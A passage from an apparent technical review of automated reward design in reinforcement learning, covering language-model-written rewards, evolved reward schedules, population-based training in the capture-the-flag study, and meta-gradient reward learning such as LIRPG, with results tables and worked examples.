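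Results also depended heavily on the size of the search. On a task in which two hands pull the cap off a pen, the success rate was 39% after one round of 16 candidates, 65% after three rounds, 90% after five and 92% after seven. With five rounds of 24 candidates it reached 95%.

All these searches need a task metric that a program can compute, but for some tasks the metric is as hard to write as the reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a racing agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They had no formula for sportsmanship, so they replaced the metric with a judge. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model then compared the agents two at a time, using video footage and driving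 data. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round.

The judge agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 79%. The system chose which five rewards to train on by checking how well each candidate matched the judge's earlier verdicts. This filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 verdicts to do clearly better than chance and a full search collected at most 40.

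Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran the search ten times and compared the resulting agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. For this final test they did use fixed measures. They judged agents by finishing position and disqualified any that made more contact with other cars, or spent more time off the track, than GT Sophy had at its worst. They needed the off-track limit because some agents took illegal shortcuts.

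| Version of the search | Agents within the limits | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Language model's comments instead of human ones | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Whether agents followed the rules depended mostly on whether a person had provided a few written comments. The automatic judge was nearly as reliable as a human expert on individual pairs, but without human comments the rewards tended to drift from round to round.

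### Rewards that change during training

A search can also let the reward change while the agent learns. For example, an exploration bonus may help early in training but distract the agent later. *RHyVE* (2026) argues that the score of a reward written by a language model depends on when the agent trains on it, because a reward that is good for refining a competent policy may be too sparse to get a weak one started. *EvoRS* (2026) revises the reward system during training on open-ended tasks because each policy update changes the responses that the system has to score.

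Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the timing directly. The agent always received the full task reward, plus three small bonuses: for causing any change, for visiting unfamiliar states, and for being near the goal. Five numbers set how the weight of each bonus rose and fell over training, so a candidate schedule consisted of 15 numbers. Four evolutionary algorithms each searched for the best schedule on two grid-world tasks that involve keys and locked doors. During the search, every candidate trained with the same seed. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then retrained the winners with ten seeds:

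| Reward | Average score, first task | Average score, second task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Schedule from CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Schedule from xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Schedule from differential evolution | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Schedule from L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |

On the first task, all four schedules scored higher than the task reward, by up to 11%. Scores varied about as much between seeds as between schedules, and the paper reports no significance test. On the second task, two of the schedules failed completely on seven of the ten seeds.

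Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba suggests that different families of algorithm suit easy and hard tasks, but the results on the second task make this doubtful. None of the four algorithms improved on the best schedule in its first batch, so the evolution that distinguishes them had no effect. CMA-ES and xNES arrived at the same relative weights, yet their average scores were 0.902 and 0.755. The difference came from either the overall size of the bonuses or chance.

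Three hand-designed schedules did worse than the task reward alone. A schedule of equal, constant bonuses scored 0 on both tasks, as did one modelled on the order in which children's motives develop. Reversing that order scored 0 on the first task but 0.628 on the second, well above the schedules from differential evolution and L-SHADE. The bonuses were tiny, but an agent could collect them at every step, which may have reduced its incentive to finish the task.

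### What a larger search space gains and costs

The main gain from searching over code is that the designer no longer has to know which terms belong in the reward. One might expect the larger space to need more candidates, but the searches over code have trained far fewer agents than the searches over weights:

| Search | What it varies | Agents trained in one search |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 4 to 6 weights and some distances | 1,000 |
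| Faust and colleagues | 3 or 4 weights | up to 1,000 |
| Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba | 15 numbers | up to about 180 |
| Eureka and R2E | code | 80 |
| Ma, Subramanian and colleagues | code | 20 |

A language model helps this search because it has learned from a great deal of code and text about physics, so most of the reward code it writes is at least plausible. It can also use more information from each trained agent than a single score.

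The language model's knowledge also narrows the search to similar rewards. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues took the rewards from their racing experiments and adjusted only the weights to match the best reward as closely as possible. The average correlation with it was nearly 1. The language model had repeatedly written much the same terms, so the rewards differed mainly in their weights, which it had guessed. The researchers conclude that tuning the weights more carefully could make good agents more common. A sensible design might therefore use a language model to write the terms and something like AutoRL to weight them.

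A search with more freedom to change the reward also depends more on the score. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise methods like Eureka for relying on coarse signals such as success rates. A success rate can rank two reward functions but does not show which line of code to change. Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, object that evolutionary searches treat the reward as a black box and so miss how changes in its structure affect performance. Eureka's reward reflection answers part of this criticism, but the metric alone still determines which function is kept. Eureka trains each candidate only once before making that choice, so a mediocre reward can advance because of a lucky random seed.

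The loss of fidelity is harder to measure. AutoRL used reward terms that engineers had chosen partly to encourage good behaviour. Its metric for the humanoid measured only distance, but every reward it selected still penalised effort and hard impacts to some degree. A language model that writes the reward from scratch may leave such terms out, and if the metric also omits them, the search does not favour rewards that restore them.

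Eureka's metric for the humanoid was running speed. Ma, Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which a person described in plain words what was wrong with the running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The resulting agent ran a little slower, with a steadier and safer gait. They showed videos of both agents to 20 people who had not worked on the project, and a large majority preferred the slower one.

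## Population-based training and the capture-the-flag agents

AutoRL trained every agent from scratch on a fixed reward. Population-based training can change the reward while the agents are learning, so the search takes about as long as a single training run. The result is a schedule of rewards specific to the training history of the agent that learned from them.

### Train, compare, copy, perturb

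In their 2017 paper on the method, Jaderberg and colleagues ask only that the training objective be correlated with the task metric. Each agent in the population has its own network weights and its own settings, such as a learning rate, and goes through this cycle:

1. Train for a while with the current settings.
2. Score the agent on the task metric.
3. Compare the score with those of other agents. If it is clearly worse, copy a better agent's network weights and settings.
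4. Change the copied settings slightly at random, and return to step 1.

In one version of step 3, each agent in the bottom 20% copies a random agent from the top 20%. In another, an agent picks a random rival and copies it only if a statistical test on their last ten scores shows that the rival is better. A typical change in step 4 multiplies a setting by 0.8 or 1.2. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the whole process as continuous training interrupted by jumps in which an agent moves to the position of a fitter one.

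A toy problem in the 2017 paper shows that copying between workers can lead them to the best solution even when each worker's training objective is incomplete. The metric is 1.2 − (a² + b²), so the best solution is a = b = 0. Two workers start at a = b = 0.9, one training on an objective that contains only a and the other on an objective that contains only b. If they work alone, each brings one number to zero, leaves the other at 0.9, and scores about 0.4. In population-based training, the weaker worker copies the better one's solution every four steps, then continues with a slightly altered version of its own objective. Both workers then reach the best solution. Most of the improvement comes from the copying, with only a little from the random changes to the objectives.

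The 2017 experiments mainly tuned the learner. On four Atari games, the search also set the weight of an intrinsic reward, and the average score rose from 147% to 181% of the human level. On a suite of three-dimensional tasks, changing the settings during training worked better than using the search's final settings throughout.

### Two objectives for one game

In their capture-the-flag study (preprint 2018, *Science* 2019), Jaderberg and colleagues made the reward one of the things agents copy and change. Two teams of two play on a randomly generated map. To score, a player touches the flag in the opponents' base and carries it home, and the capture counts only if their team's flag is still there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. Agents see the screen as pixels and receive points for 13 kinds of event.

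Let ρₜ be the points signal at step t, which identifies the event, and let w be an agent's private table of what each event is worth. The two loops have different objectives:

J_inner = E [ w(ρ₀) + γ w(ρ₁) + γ² w(ρ₂) + … ]

J_outer = the probability that the agent's team wins

The inner loop trains the policy to raise J_inner. The outer loop changes w and the learner's settings to raise J_outer. Both objectives are averages over random maps and over teammates and opponents from the population.

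With γ = 0.99, a win at the end of a match has a discounted value of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at the start, 4,500 steps earlier. The outer objective has no discount, so a win counts in full no matter how early the decisive move came.

These are the 13 events, with the sign that the researchers gave each one and the points that the standard game, Quake III Arena, awards for it:

| Event | Starting sign | Standard points |
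|---|---|---|
| I was tagged while carrying the flag | − | 0 |
| I was tagged without the flag | − | 0 |
| I captured the flag | + | 6 |
| I picked up the flag | + | 1 |
| I returned the flag | + | 1 |
| My teammate captured the flag | + | 5 |
| My teammate picked up the flag | + | 0 |
| My teammate returned the flag | + | 0 |
| I tagged an opponent carrying the flag | + | 2 |
| I tagged an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
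| The opponents captured the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents picked up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents returned the flag | − | 0 |

Each agent's table began with these signs, scaled by random factors between 0.1 and 10. Later changes only rescaled the values, so no event's reward could change sign. The researchers had therefore fixed which events were good or bad, and the search determined how much each one mattered.

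### One copy-and-perturb step

The population had 30 agents, each with an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If two agents' ratings differ by d, a team of two copies of the stronger one beats a team of two copies of the weaker one with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−2d/400))

From time to time, the outer loop picked a random rival for an agent and used this formula to predict the result. If the stronger agent was predicted to win at least 70% of matches, which takes a rating gap of about 74 points, the weaker one copied its policy, reward values and learner settings. (The preprint says an agent copies if its win probability is "less than 70%". Taken literally, this would make some stronger agents copy weaker ones, so the preprint probably means the rule given here.) Each copied value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down.

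In an invented example, agent A has a rating of 1,150 and agent B a rating of 1,250. The formula gives B a 76% chance of winning, so A copies B. Four of the 13 reward values might look like this:

| Event | A before | B | A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| I picked up the flag | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| I captured the flag | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| I tagged an opponent without the flag | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The opponents captured the flag | −0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

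Agent A now plays exactly as B does, but it gets a reward of 1.2 for a tag instead of 1.0. It trains for at least 1,000 games before it can copy and change again. If the higher reward makes it win more, its rating rises and other agents start to copy it. If it falls far enough behind, it copies another agent and loses the 1.2 reward.

Most steps change the reward less than this. Each of the 13 values has a 5% chance of changing, so about half of all copies inherit the reward unchanged. The pause between copies also limits an agent to about 450 copies in the 450,000 games of training.

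### From fetching flags to stopping opponents

Early in training, the agents' reward tables put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. The agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Around the middle of training they often followed a teammate, but they mostly stopped doing so later. They defended their home base more towards the end, in line with the growing penalty for opposing captures.

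This order makes sense for the game, because an agent that can't find a flag doesn't benefit from fine distinctions between kinds of defence, and once every agent can fetch flags, matches depend more on stopping the other side. But the shift alone doesn't prove that the new values helped. Four increases of 20% double a value, and a lineage with hundreds of copies could accumulate them partly by chance. Copying also transfers the whole policy along with the reward, so a mediocre reward can spread because it belongs to an agent that already plays well, much like the shielding in Ackley and Littman's simulation.

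### Better than strong human players

DeepMind's summary of the published study, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), charts the agents' ratings over training. Agents trained on wins alone stayed close to the level of random play, at about 500. Agents that played against themselves and trained on the standard points improved but levelled off below strong human players, defined as the top fifth of 40 people with experience of such games. The agents with evolved rewards passed average humans after about 100,000 games and strong humans after about 180,000, and ended near 1,600.

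In the tournament, teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than teams of two humans. The participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than human teammates.

Part of this lead came from fast and accurate aiming. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average and hit with 80% of their tags, while humans took 559 milliseconds and hit with 48%. When Jaderberg and colleagues discarded some of the agents' successful tags to lower their accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did. The researchers later trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their matches against these agents.

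### How much the evolved reward contributed

Unlike the self-play agents, the full agent trained in a population with varied partners, had a reward that evolved, and used a network with one part that updated quickly and another that updated slowly. To separate these effects, Jaderberg and colleagues trained partial versions. The two that come closest to isolating the effect of the reward both trained in a population with the simpler network, but one used the standard points and the other used rewards that evolved.

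The preprint gives a direct numerical comparison on "fetch", a version of the game without opponents, in which a team of two copies of an agent collects as many flags as it can:

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, standard points | 9 |
| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved reward | 23 |
| Population, evolved reward, two-speed network | 37 |

The evolved reward raised the count from 14 to 23, and the better network raised it further to 37. Weak agents copied strong ones in both population versions, so copying alone cannot explain the increase from 14 to 23.

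This comparison has several limitations. Fetch has no opponents, so tagging and defence earn nothing there, although the reward came to weight them more heavily. The standard points are also an easy baseline to beat, because they were written to score human players, give nothing for seven of the 13 events, and include no penalties. An engineer who adjusted all 13 values by hand might have closed some of the gap. None of the partial versions trained a new agent on the final values from the start or replayed the whole schedule, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of changing the reward during training from the benefit of ending up with better values.

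How well the evolved reward works depends on the rest of the agent. *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues, 2020) reused the capture-the-flag training, including the evolution of rewards, and changed only the memory part of the network and its related training terms. Against the game's scripted players at the second-highest level, agents with a simple memory network won 50% of matches, while those with the best designs won nearly 90%. A reward search can make a sparse goal learnable, but the agent also needs enough memory to find its way back with the flag.

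### Winning as a task metric

Winning is an unusually faithful metric for capture-the-flag agents because the rules of the game already define success, so the designer doesn't have to turn a vague goal into a number. Distance travelled is a less faithful metric for a walking humanoid because it leaves out how the humanoid should walk.

Even here, the designers had to adjust the environment so that the win metric reflected skill. They randomly rotated each indoor map because agents could otherwise have used the sky in the background as a compass and won more matches without being more skilled.

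The win rate also depends on the opponents, who came from a changing population even though the rule for deciding the winner stayed fixed. Suppose there are three styles of play. Attackers beat campers 80% of the time, campers beat defenders 80% of the time, and defenders beat attackers 80% of the time. In a population of five attackers, 20 campers and five defenders, an attacker that meets the others at random wins 66% of its matches. If the campers and defenders swap numbers, the same attacker wins 34%, though it plays exactly as before. The outer loop would spread the attacker's reward in the first population and remove it in the second. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi proposes Nash averaging, a way of averaging match results that stays unbiased when someone adds weak agents to the pool.

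Jaderberg and colleagues checked for this problem by testing their agents against outside players, both scripted and human. They also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. The testers played as a team, could talk to each other, and faced two agents that had stopped learning. On one complex map that the agents had never trained on, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They had studied and mapped the agents' favourite routes and coordinated their own runs to avoid them.

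When the map changed with every match, as it had in training, the testers found no such strategy. Even after 12 hours of practice, they won only 25% of matches and drew 6.3%. The agents were therefore robust under the conditions the metric covered. Training had not penalized predictable routes, because no opponent could study them on a fixed map. If the designers had wanted agents that could withstand a prepared opponent on a familiar map, the win rate within the population would have overstated their success.

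### Greedy selection

In their conclusion, Jaderberg and colleagues list the greediness of population-based training among the limits of their method. An agent's survival depends on its current score, so selection favours a change that helps now over one that would help more later. The pause after each copy reduces this bias only slightly, because it lasts 1,000 games, or about 0.2% of training. A higher reward for defence, for instance, may help only after opponents have learned to attack well, and by then the agents that had it may have been overwritten. Meta-gradient methods have a similar bias towards quick gains.

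The clearest evidence comes from the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. Lowering it usually improves the score at once but slows further learning. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) describes an experiment that used population-based training to tune the learning rate of an image classifier. The training method cut the rate almost immediately. A new network trained on the resulting schedule classified 71.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand.

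The remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups. One group selects on the current score as before. The others select the networks that improve fastest when trained with the next group's settings. For example, a network trained at a high learning rate may score low at first but improve quickly once the rate drops, and FIRE PBT counts that improvement when selecting networks. Its schedule reached 76.5%. On two simulated walking tasks, it also learned faster and reached higher final scores than ordinary population-based training.

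Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, traced the problem to how often the population makes its comparisons. They tuned the learning rate and the incentive for random exploration on five simulated robots, with 32 agents and a comparison every million steps. In random search, which served as a baseline, 32 agents kept their initial settings and never copied each other. The scores show how the early leader can fall behind:

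| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | Population-based, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | Population-based, 1 billion steps | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
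| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, the population was ahead at 50 million steps and then hardly improved for the next 950 million. Doulazmi and colleagues describe two ways a population can stall. The settings can collapse, for example when every agent ends up with a low learning rate and can only refine what it already does. The policies can also collapse, because repeated copying fills the population with near-identical agents. On the humanoid, a population can get stuck on running with one leg.

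Doulazmi and colleagues' method runs four groups of agents that make comparisons every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. If an agent in a slow group outperforms one in a fast group, the fast group copies both its weights and its settings. If the fast agent does better, the slow group copies only its weights, so it doesn't inherit a learning rate that was cut too early. Doulazmi and colleagues also fixed all the settings and let agents copy only weights. This still improved performance considerably, because copying spreads the weights of whichever agent happened to learn well. A population's success therefore isn't enough to show that the settings it found are good.

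Some variants of population-based training choose new settings with a statistical model instead of random changes, but they are still greedy. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, show that these variants are guaranteed to lead to the greedy schedule, whereas earlier papers had claimed they lead to the best one. They conclude that no single variant is best both when short-term gains help in the long run and when they do harm. Their *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) uses restarts to adjust the interval between changes automatically. All these remedies were tested on settings of the learner, so it is not yet known how well they work for evolved rewards.

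### Populations of language models

By late 2026, the method was being used to train language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, train eight copies of a model at once on puzzles, mathematics, coding and office tasks. A program or another model checks each answer and gives the reward. The search tunes the learner but does not change the checker's reward, and it scores each model on problems not used in training.

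Xu and colleagues replace models less readily than the original method does, because scores on a few hundred problems are noisy and frequent copying makes the models too similar. A model in the bottom quarter copies another model only if it trails the leader by a wide margin. If the margin is small, it keeps its weights and changes only its settings.

On the puzzles, they compared this with eight models that trained separately, starting from either well-tuned or poorly chosen settings:

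| Method | Accuracy, tuned start | Accuracy, poor start |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Changing the settings improved on copying alone only when the search had a poor start. It then added about six points, though most of the gain still came from copying. During scoring, the search could also change the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, while the separately trained models kept theirs fixed. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better temperature for the test rather than better learning.

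Xu and colleagues then combined the population's final settings on a second set of tasks into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it. These did better than models trained with the original settings but worse than the population. Dalibard and Jaderberg had more success with their image classifier. They replayed the full schedule from the beginning instead of using only its last values, and the new networks did about as well as those from the search.

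## Learning a reward by meta-gradient

The searches described so far have to try a reward to find out whether it is better. A meta-gradient method calculates how each of the reward's parameters affects the agent's score and adjusts them all at once, so the reward can be a neural network instead of a formula with a handful of weights. In practice, however, the outer loop can only account for the reward's effects over a short stretch of the agent's training.

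### Gradient ascent through a planner

In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis applied the idea to agents that plan ahead with a model of their environment rather than learn. Their method is called policy gradient for reward design (PGRD). Zheng and colleagues explain that it treats the reward as a parameter of the planning process, so gradient ascent can tune the reward as long as the planner's output changes smoothly with it.

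Suppose moving right earns a planner a bonus of w, moving left earns nothing, and the planner moves right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 both moves are equally likely and the slope of this probability is 0.25, so a bonus of 0.01 raises the chance of moving right by about 0.0025. If moving right is worth one more point on the task metric than moving left, the score's derivative with respect to w is also 0.25, and the outer loop raises w. If the planner instead always took the move with the higher total, its choice would switch from left to right as w passed zero and stay the same everywhere else, so the derivative would be zero on either side of the switch and the outer loop couldn't use it to improve w.

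In 2016, Guo and colleagues extended PGRD to Atari games, learning a reward bonus from screen images and using the game emulator as the planner's model. But most agents in reinforcement learning have no model to plan with. Reward affects their behaviour only through updates to their policy, so the derivative has to pass through those updates.

### Differentiating through a learning step

In 2018, Zheng and colleagues worked out how to do this for policy-gradient learners, which adjust a policy's parameters θ so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Their method, LIRPG (learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient), adds a second network with its own parameters η that takes an observation and an action and outputs a learned reward between −1 and 1.

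Each round begins with an ordinary policy step, which uses the sum of the task reward and the learned reward:

θ′ = θ + α (G_task + λ G_learned) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here a is an action that the agent took in state s. G_task and G_learned are the discounted sums of the two rewards from that moment on. The last factor is the direction in which moving θ makes the action more likely, α is the step size, and λ is the weight of the learned reward.

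Next comes the step for the reward network. Let J be the expected task return, without the learned reward. The parameters η affect J only through the updated policy θ′, so the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

An ordinary policy gradient estimates the first factor, the effect of the updated policy on the score:

dJ/dθ′ ≈ G_task ∇_θ′ log π_θ′(a | s)

The second factor is the effect of the reward on the updated policy. In the policy step, neither θ nor G_task depends on η, so only the learned return remains:

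dθ′/dη = α λ (dG_learned/dη) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

LIRPG multiplies the two factors and moves η a small step in the resulting direction. This raises the learned reward for an action when making that action more likely would raise the task return.

### A two-action example

In an invented task, an agent chooses once between two actions. The first earns a task reward of 1 and the second 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and picks the first action with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, each action has probability 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, the policy trains only on a learned bonus for the first action, η, which starts at 0, and gradients are exact averages.

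1. The expected bonus is p × η. Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)η = 0.25η. With an inner step size of 1, the policy step gives θ′ = 0 + 0.25η. Since η is 0, the policy doesn't move yet.
2. The updated policy would still have moved by 0.25 for each unit of bonus, so dθ′/dη = 0.25.
3. The expected task reward is p, and its slope at θ′ = 0 is dJ/dθ′ = 0.25.
4. The meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

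With an outer step size of 8, the bonus rises to 8 × 0.0625 = 0.5. The next policy step then moves θ to 0.125 and lifts the probability of the first action to about 0.531. The first three rounds look like this:

| Round | Bonus used in the policy step | Probability of the first action afterwards | Meta-gradient | New bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.0625 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.531 | 0.0623 | 1.00 |
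| 3 | 1.00 | 0.592 | 0.0601 | 1.48 |

The same calculation for a bonus on the second action gives −0.0625, so the method finds the sign of a reward as well as its size. In the capture-the-flag work, the designers had to supply the signs.

An agent trained directly on the task reward would have reached a probability of 0.675 after three steps. The learned bonus doesn't help here because the task already rewards the right action immediately. It is more useful when the task reward is delayed, because the reward network can learn to reward the agent as soon as it acts.

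### Using the same data twice

Strictly, dJ/dθ′ requires fresh experience, because it concerns the updated policy and the agent gathered its data with the old one. That would mean playing two episodes (runs of the task from start to finish) for every update. LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the mismatch with importance sampling, which weights each action by how much more or less likely it has become:

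weight = π_θ′(a | s) / π_θ(a | s)

Suppose the agent in the example chose each action 50 times before the second policy step. That step raises the probability of the first action from 0.5 to 0.531, so each choice of that action counts as 1.062 choices, and each choice of the other action counts as 0.938. The weighted average of the task reward is 50 × 1.062 / 100 = 0.531, which is what the new policy would earn.

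The correction is exact for a single choice but approximate over a long episode, because it reweights each action separately and ignores that the new policy would reach different states and act differently later. LIRPG also evaluates each policy step on the same episode that produced it, which introduces a bias. If the agent got lucky in that episode, the step looks better than it is. Both errors should be small when the policy steps are small.

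### Atari and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to A2C, then a standard policy-gradient learner, and trained it on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. The agents with a learned reward scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them. They also did better than agents that received a constant bonus for staying alive on 13 of the games.

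The 15 wins are weaker evidence than they look. For each game, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of two of LIRPG's settings and reported the best result, which luck can inflate, while A2C kept its default settings. The outer loop also optimised something slightly different from the game score, because training clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, as was usual for Atari. A gain of 10 points therefore counted as much as a gain of 1,000.

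The second set of experiments was a fairer test. It used five simulated robots in MuJoCo, with PPO as the learner, ten seeds per robot, and no tuning of LIRPG to individual robots. The environment accumulated the task reward and delivered it every 20 steps, which made the tasks harder. LIRPG improved on PPO for the hopper, the half-cheetah, the walker and the humanoid, but did worse on the ant.

The guarantee behind free search does not rule out doing worse than training on the metric's own reward, as happened on the ant. LIRPG could recover that reward by setting its learned reward to zero everywhere, but it only follows the local gradient and never checks whether the agent would have done better without the learned reward.

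In a further test on the same robots, the policy trained on the learned reward alone, so the task reward affected it only through the updates to the reward network. The results were about the same as with both rewards on three of the five robots, worse on the hopper, and better on the half-cheetah. A constant bonus for staying alive could not have produced these results, because it does not reward forward movement.

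These results date from 2018, and both baselines were ordinary learners of that period. Devidze (2024) notes in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that LIRPG works only with policy-gradient learners and struggles when task rewards are extremely sparse, because it needs some non-zero reward before it can update the reward network. If the agent has never scored, G_task is zero for every action in its data, so the meta-gradient is zero too. LIRPG therefore can't help an agent find its first success, though it can provide an earlier signal for rewards that arrive late.

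Devidze's alternative, ExploRS, adds an exploration bonus to the learned reward so that the agent keeps visiting new places before it has scored. It alternates between improving the reward and the policy, and it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Devidze tested it with policy-gradient and Q-learning agents on small navigation tasks, some with misleading rewards.

### Rewards for a whole lifetime

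LIRPG evaluates a reward by the return from a single episode. Singh and colleagues had defined the optimal reward as the one that maximizes the agent's score over its whole lifetime. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) returns to that definition and uses meta-gradients to find the reward.

In their method, every lifetime begins with a random policy and a task drawn from a family of related tasks. The policy trains only on the learned reward. Only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime. The outer loop ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times.

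The reward network is recurrent, so it has a memory. It receives all the states, actions, task rewards and episode ends in the lifetime so far. It can therefore reward an agent for entering a room on the first visit but not on the tenth.

One of the test worlds, Random ABC, shows the benefit of scoring whole lifetimes instead of single episodes. A small room contains three objects, and an episode ends when the agent touches one. At the start of each lifetime, the environment randomly draws a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. The values then stay fixed for 50 episodes. In a single episode, C is the best choice, with an average value of 0.25 against 0 for A. An agent that always chooses C earns 12.5 per lifetime on average. An agent that tries A and C once each, then sticks with the better of the two, which is worth 0.396 on average, earns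 0 + 0.25 + 48 × 0.396 = 19.25. An outer loop that scores single episodes counts the first visit to A as a loss of 0.25, whereas one that scores lifetimes also counts the reward the agent later gains from knowing A's value.

The learned reward encouraged the better strategy. It drew new agents towards A and C in the first few episodes, then towards whichever was worth more, and it penalised visits to B throughout. The agents performed nearly as well as a hand-written strategy that tries A, then C, then repeats the better one.

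In another world, the agent had to find an invisible goal in one of four rooms. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then favoured only the goal. Agents learned faster with this reward than with the task reward, either alone or with a standard bonus for rarely visited states. That bonus kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it.

In a third world, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open any of three boxes. The key had no value in itself. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration.

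The fourth world is the most relevant to whether a searched reward should be free to contradict the task. In it, objects A and C were worth 1 and −1 and swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward started to penalise the agent for going to the object that was still better. This made the policy less certain, so the agent adapted faster when the values changed. The searched reward therefore raised the lifetime score by opposing the task reward for those few episodes. However, this gain depends on the swap schedule. If the values never changed, the same reward would probably still push agents away from the better object at the same times, with no benefit.

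### New agents and new actions

A reward learned from a family of tasks might be useful to agents other than those it was trained with. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC by comparing their learned reward with two methods that transfer a policy instead. MAML learns a starting policy that adapts quickly to a new task. RL² trains a recurrent network that adapts to a new task through changes in its memory.

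| Change to the agent | Learned reward | Transferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slow start; ends above MAML and close to RL² | Both good from the start; RL² best overall |
| Left and right swapped, up and down swapped | Still useful | Both do poorly |
| Four diagonal moves added | Still useful | Cannot be used |
| Q-learning instead of the original learner | Still useful | Cannot be used |

If nothing changes, transferring the policy is better, because a new agent with only a learned reward has to start again from random behaviour. But if the controls are reversed, a policy that has learned to press "left" moves the agent the wrong way. The learned reward still works, because it rewards changes of state, such as arriving at A, and the agent can discover which actions cause them. LIRPG's reward network takes the action as an input, so reversed controls would probably have made its rewards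 misleading.

The paper's abstract describes this as generalising to changes in the environment's dynamics, but the tests changed only what the agent's actions did. The room, the objects and the range of their values stayed the same, so the results don't show that a learned reward would still work with new obstacles or on a new kind of task. The success with Q-learning is still notable, because the best reward can differ greatly between learners, as the humanoid weights did in the AutoRL experiments. A reward can evidently help a learner it wasn't fitted to, even if it isn't the best reward for that learner.

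### Why short horizons favour quick gains

LIRPG looks ahead by one policy update. A reward that helps only after hundreds of updates has almost no effect on the score after one, so the meta-gradient hardly registers it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, rewrite the one-step formula in a way that makes this easier to see:

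dJ/dη = α × (policy gradient of the task reward) · (change in the policy gradient of the learned reward per unit of η)

The dot product is positive when the two directions agree and negative when they conflict, so a one-step meta-gradient increases the rewards that push the policy in the direction that immediately improves the task return.

That can be the wrong direction. In another invented example, a robot decides whether to fetch a key and then tries to open a box worth 1. The time lost fetching the key subtracts 0.05. At first, the robot fetches the key half the time, and when it has the key, it opens the box only 1% of the time. Each fetch therefore loses 0.04 on average.

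Suppose the learned reward can include a bonus for fetching the key. With the same kind of policy and inner step size as in the two-action example, the meta-gradient for this bonus is 0.25 × 0.25 × (−0.04) = −0.0025. Because the gradient is negative, the outer loop turns the bonus into a penalty, and the robot learns to leave the key alone. Yet every fetch gives the robot practice with the box, and fetching becomes worthwhile once it opens the box more than 5% of the time. If the robot kept fetching the key half the time, it would need about 170 policy updates to reach that rate. An outer loop that looks only one or five updates ahead stops long before then.

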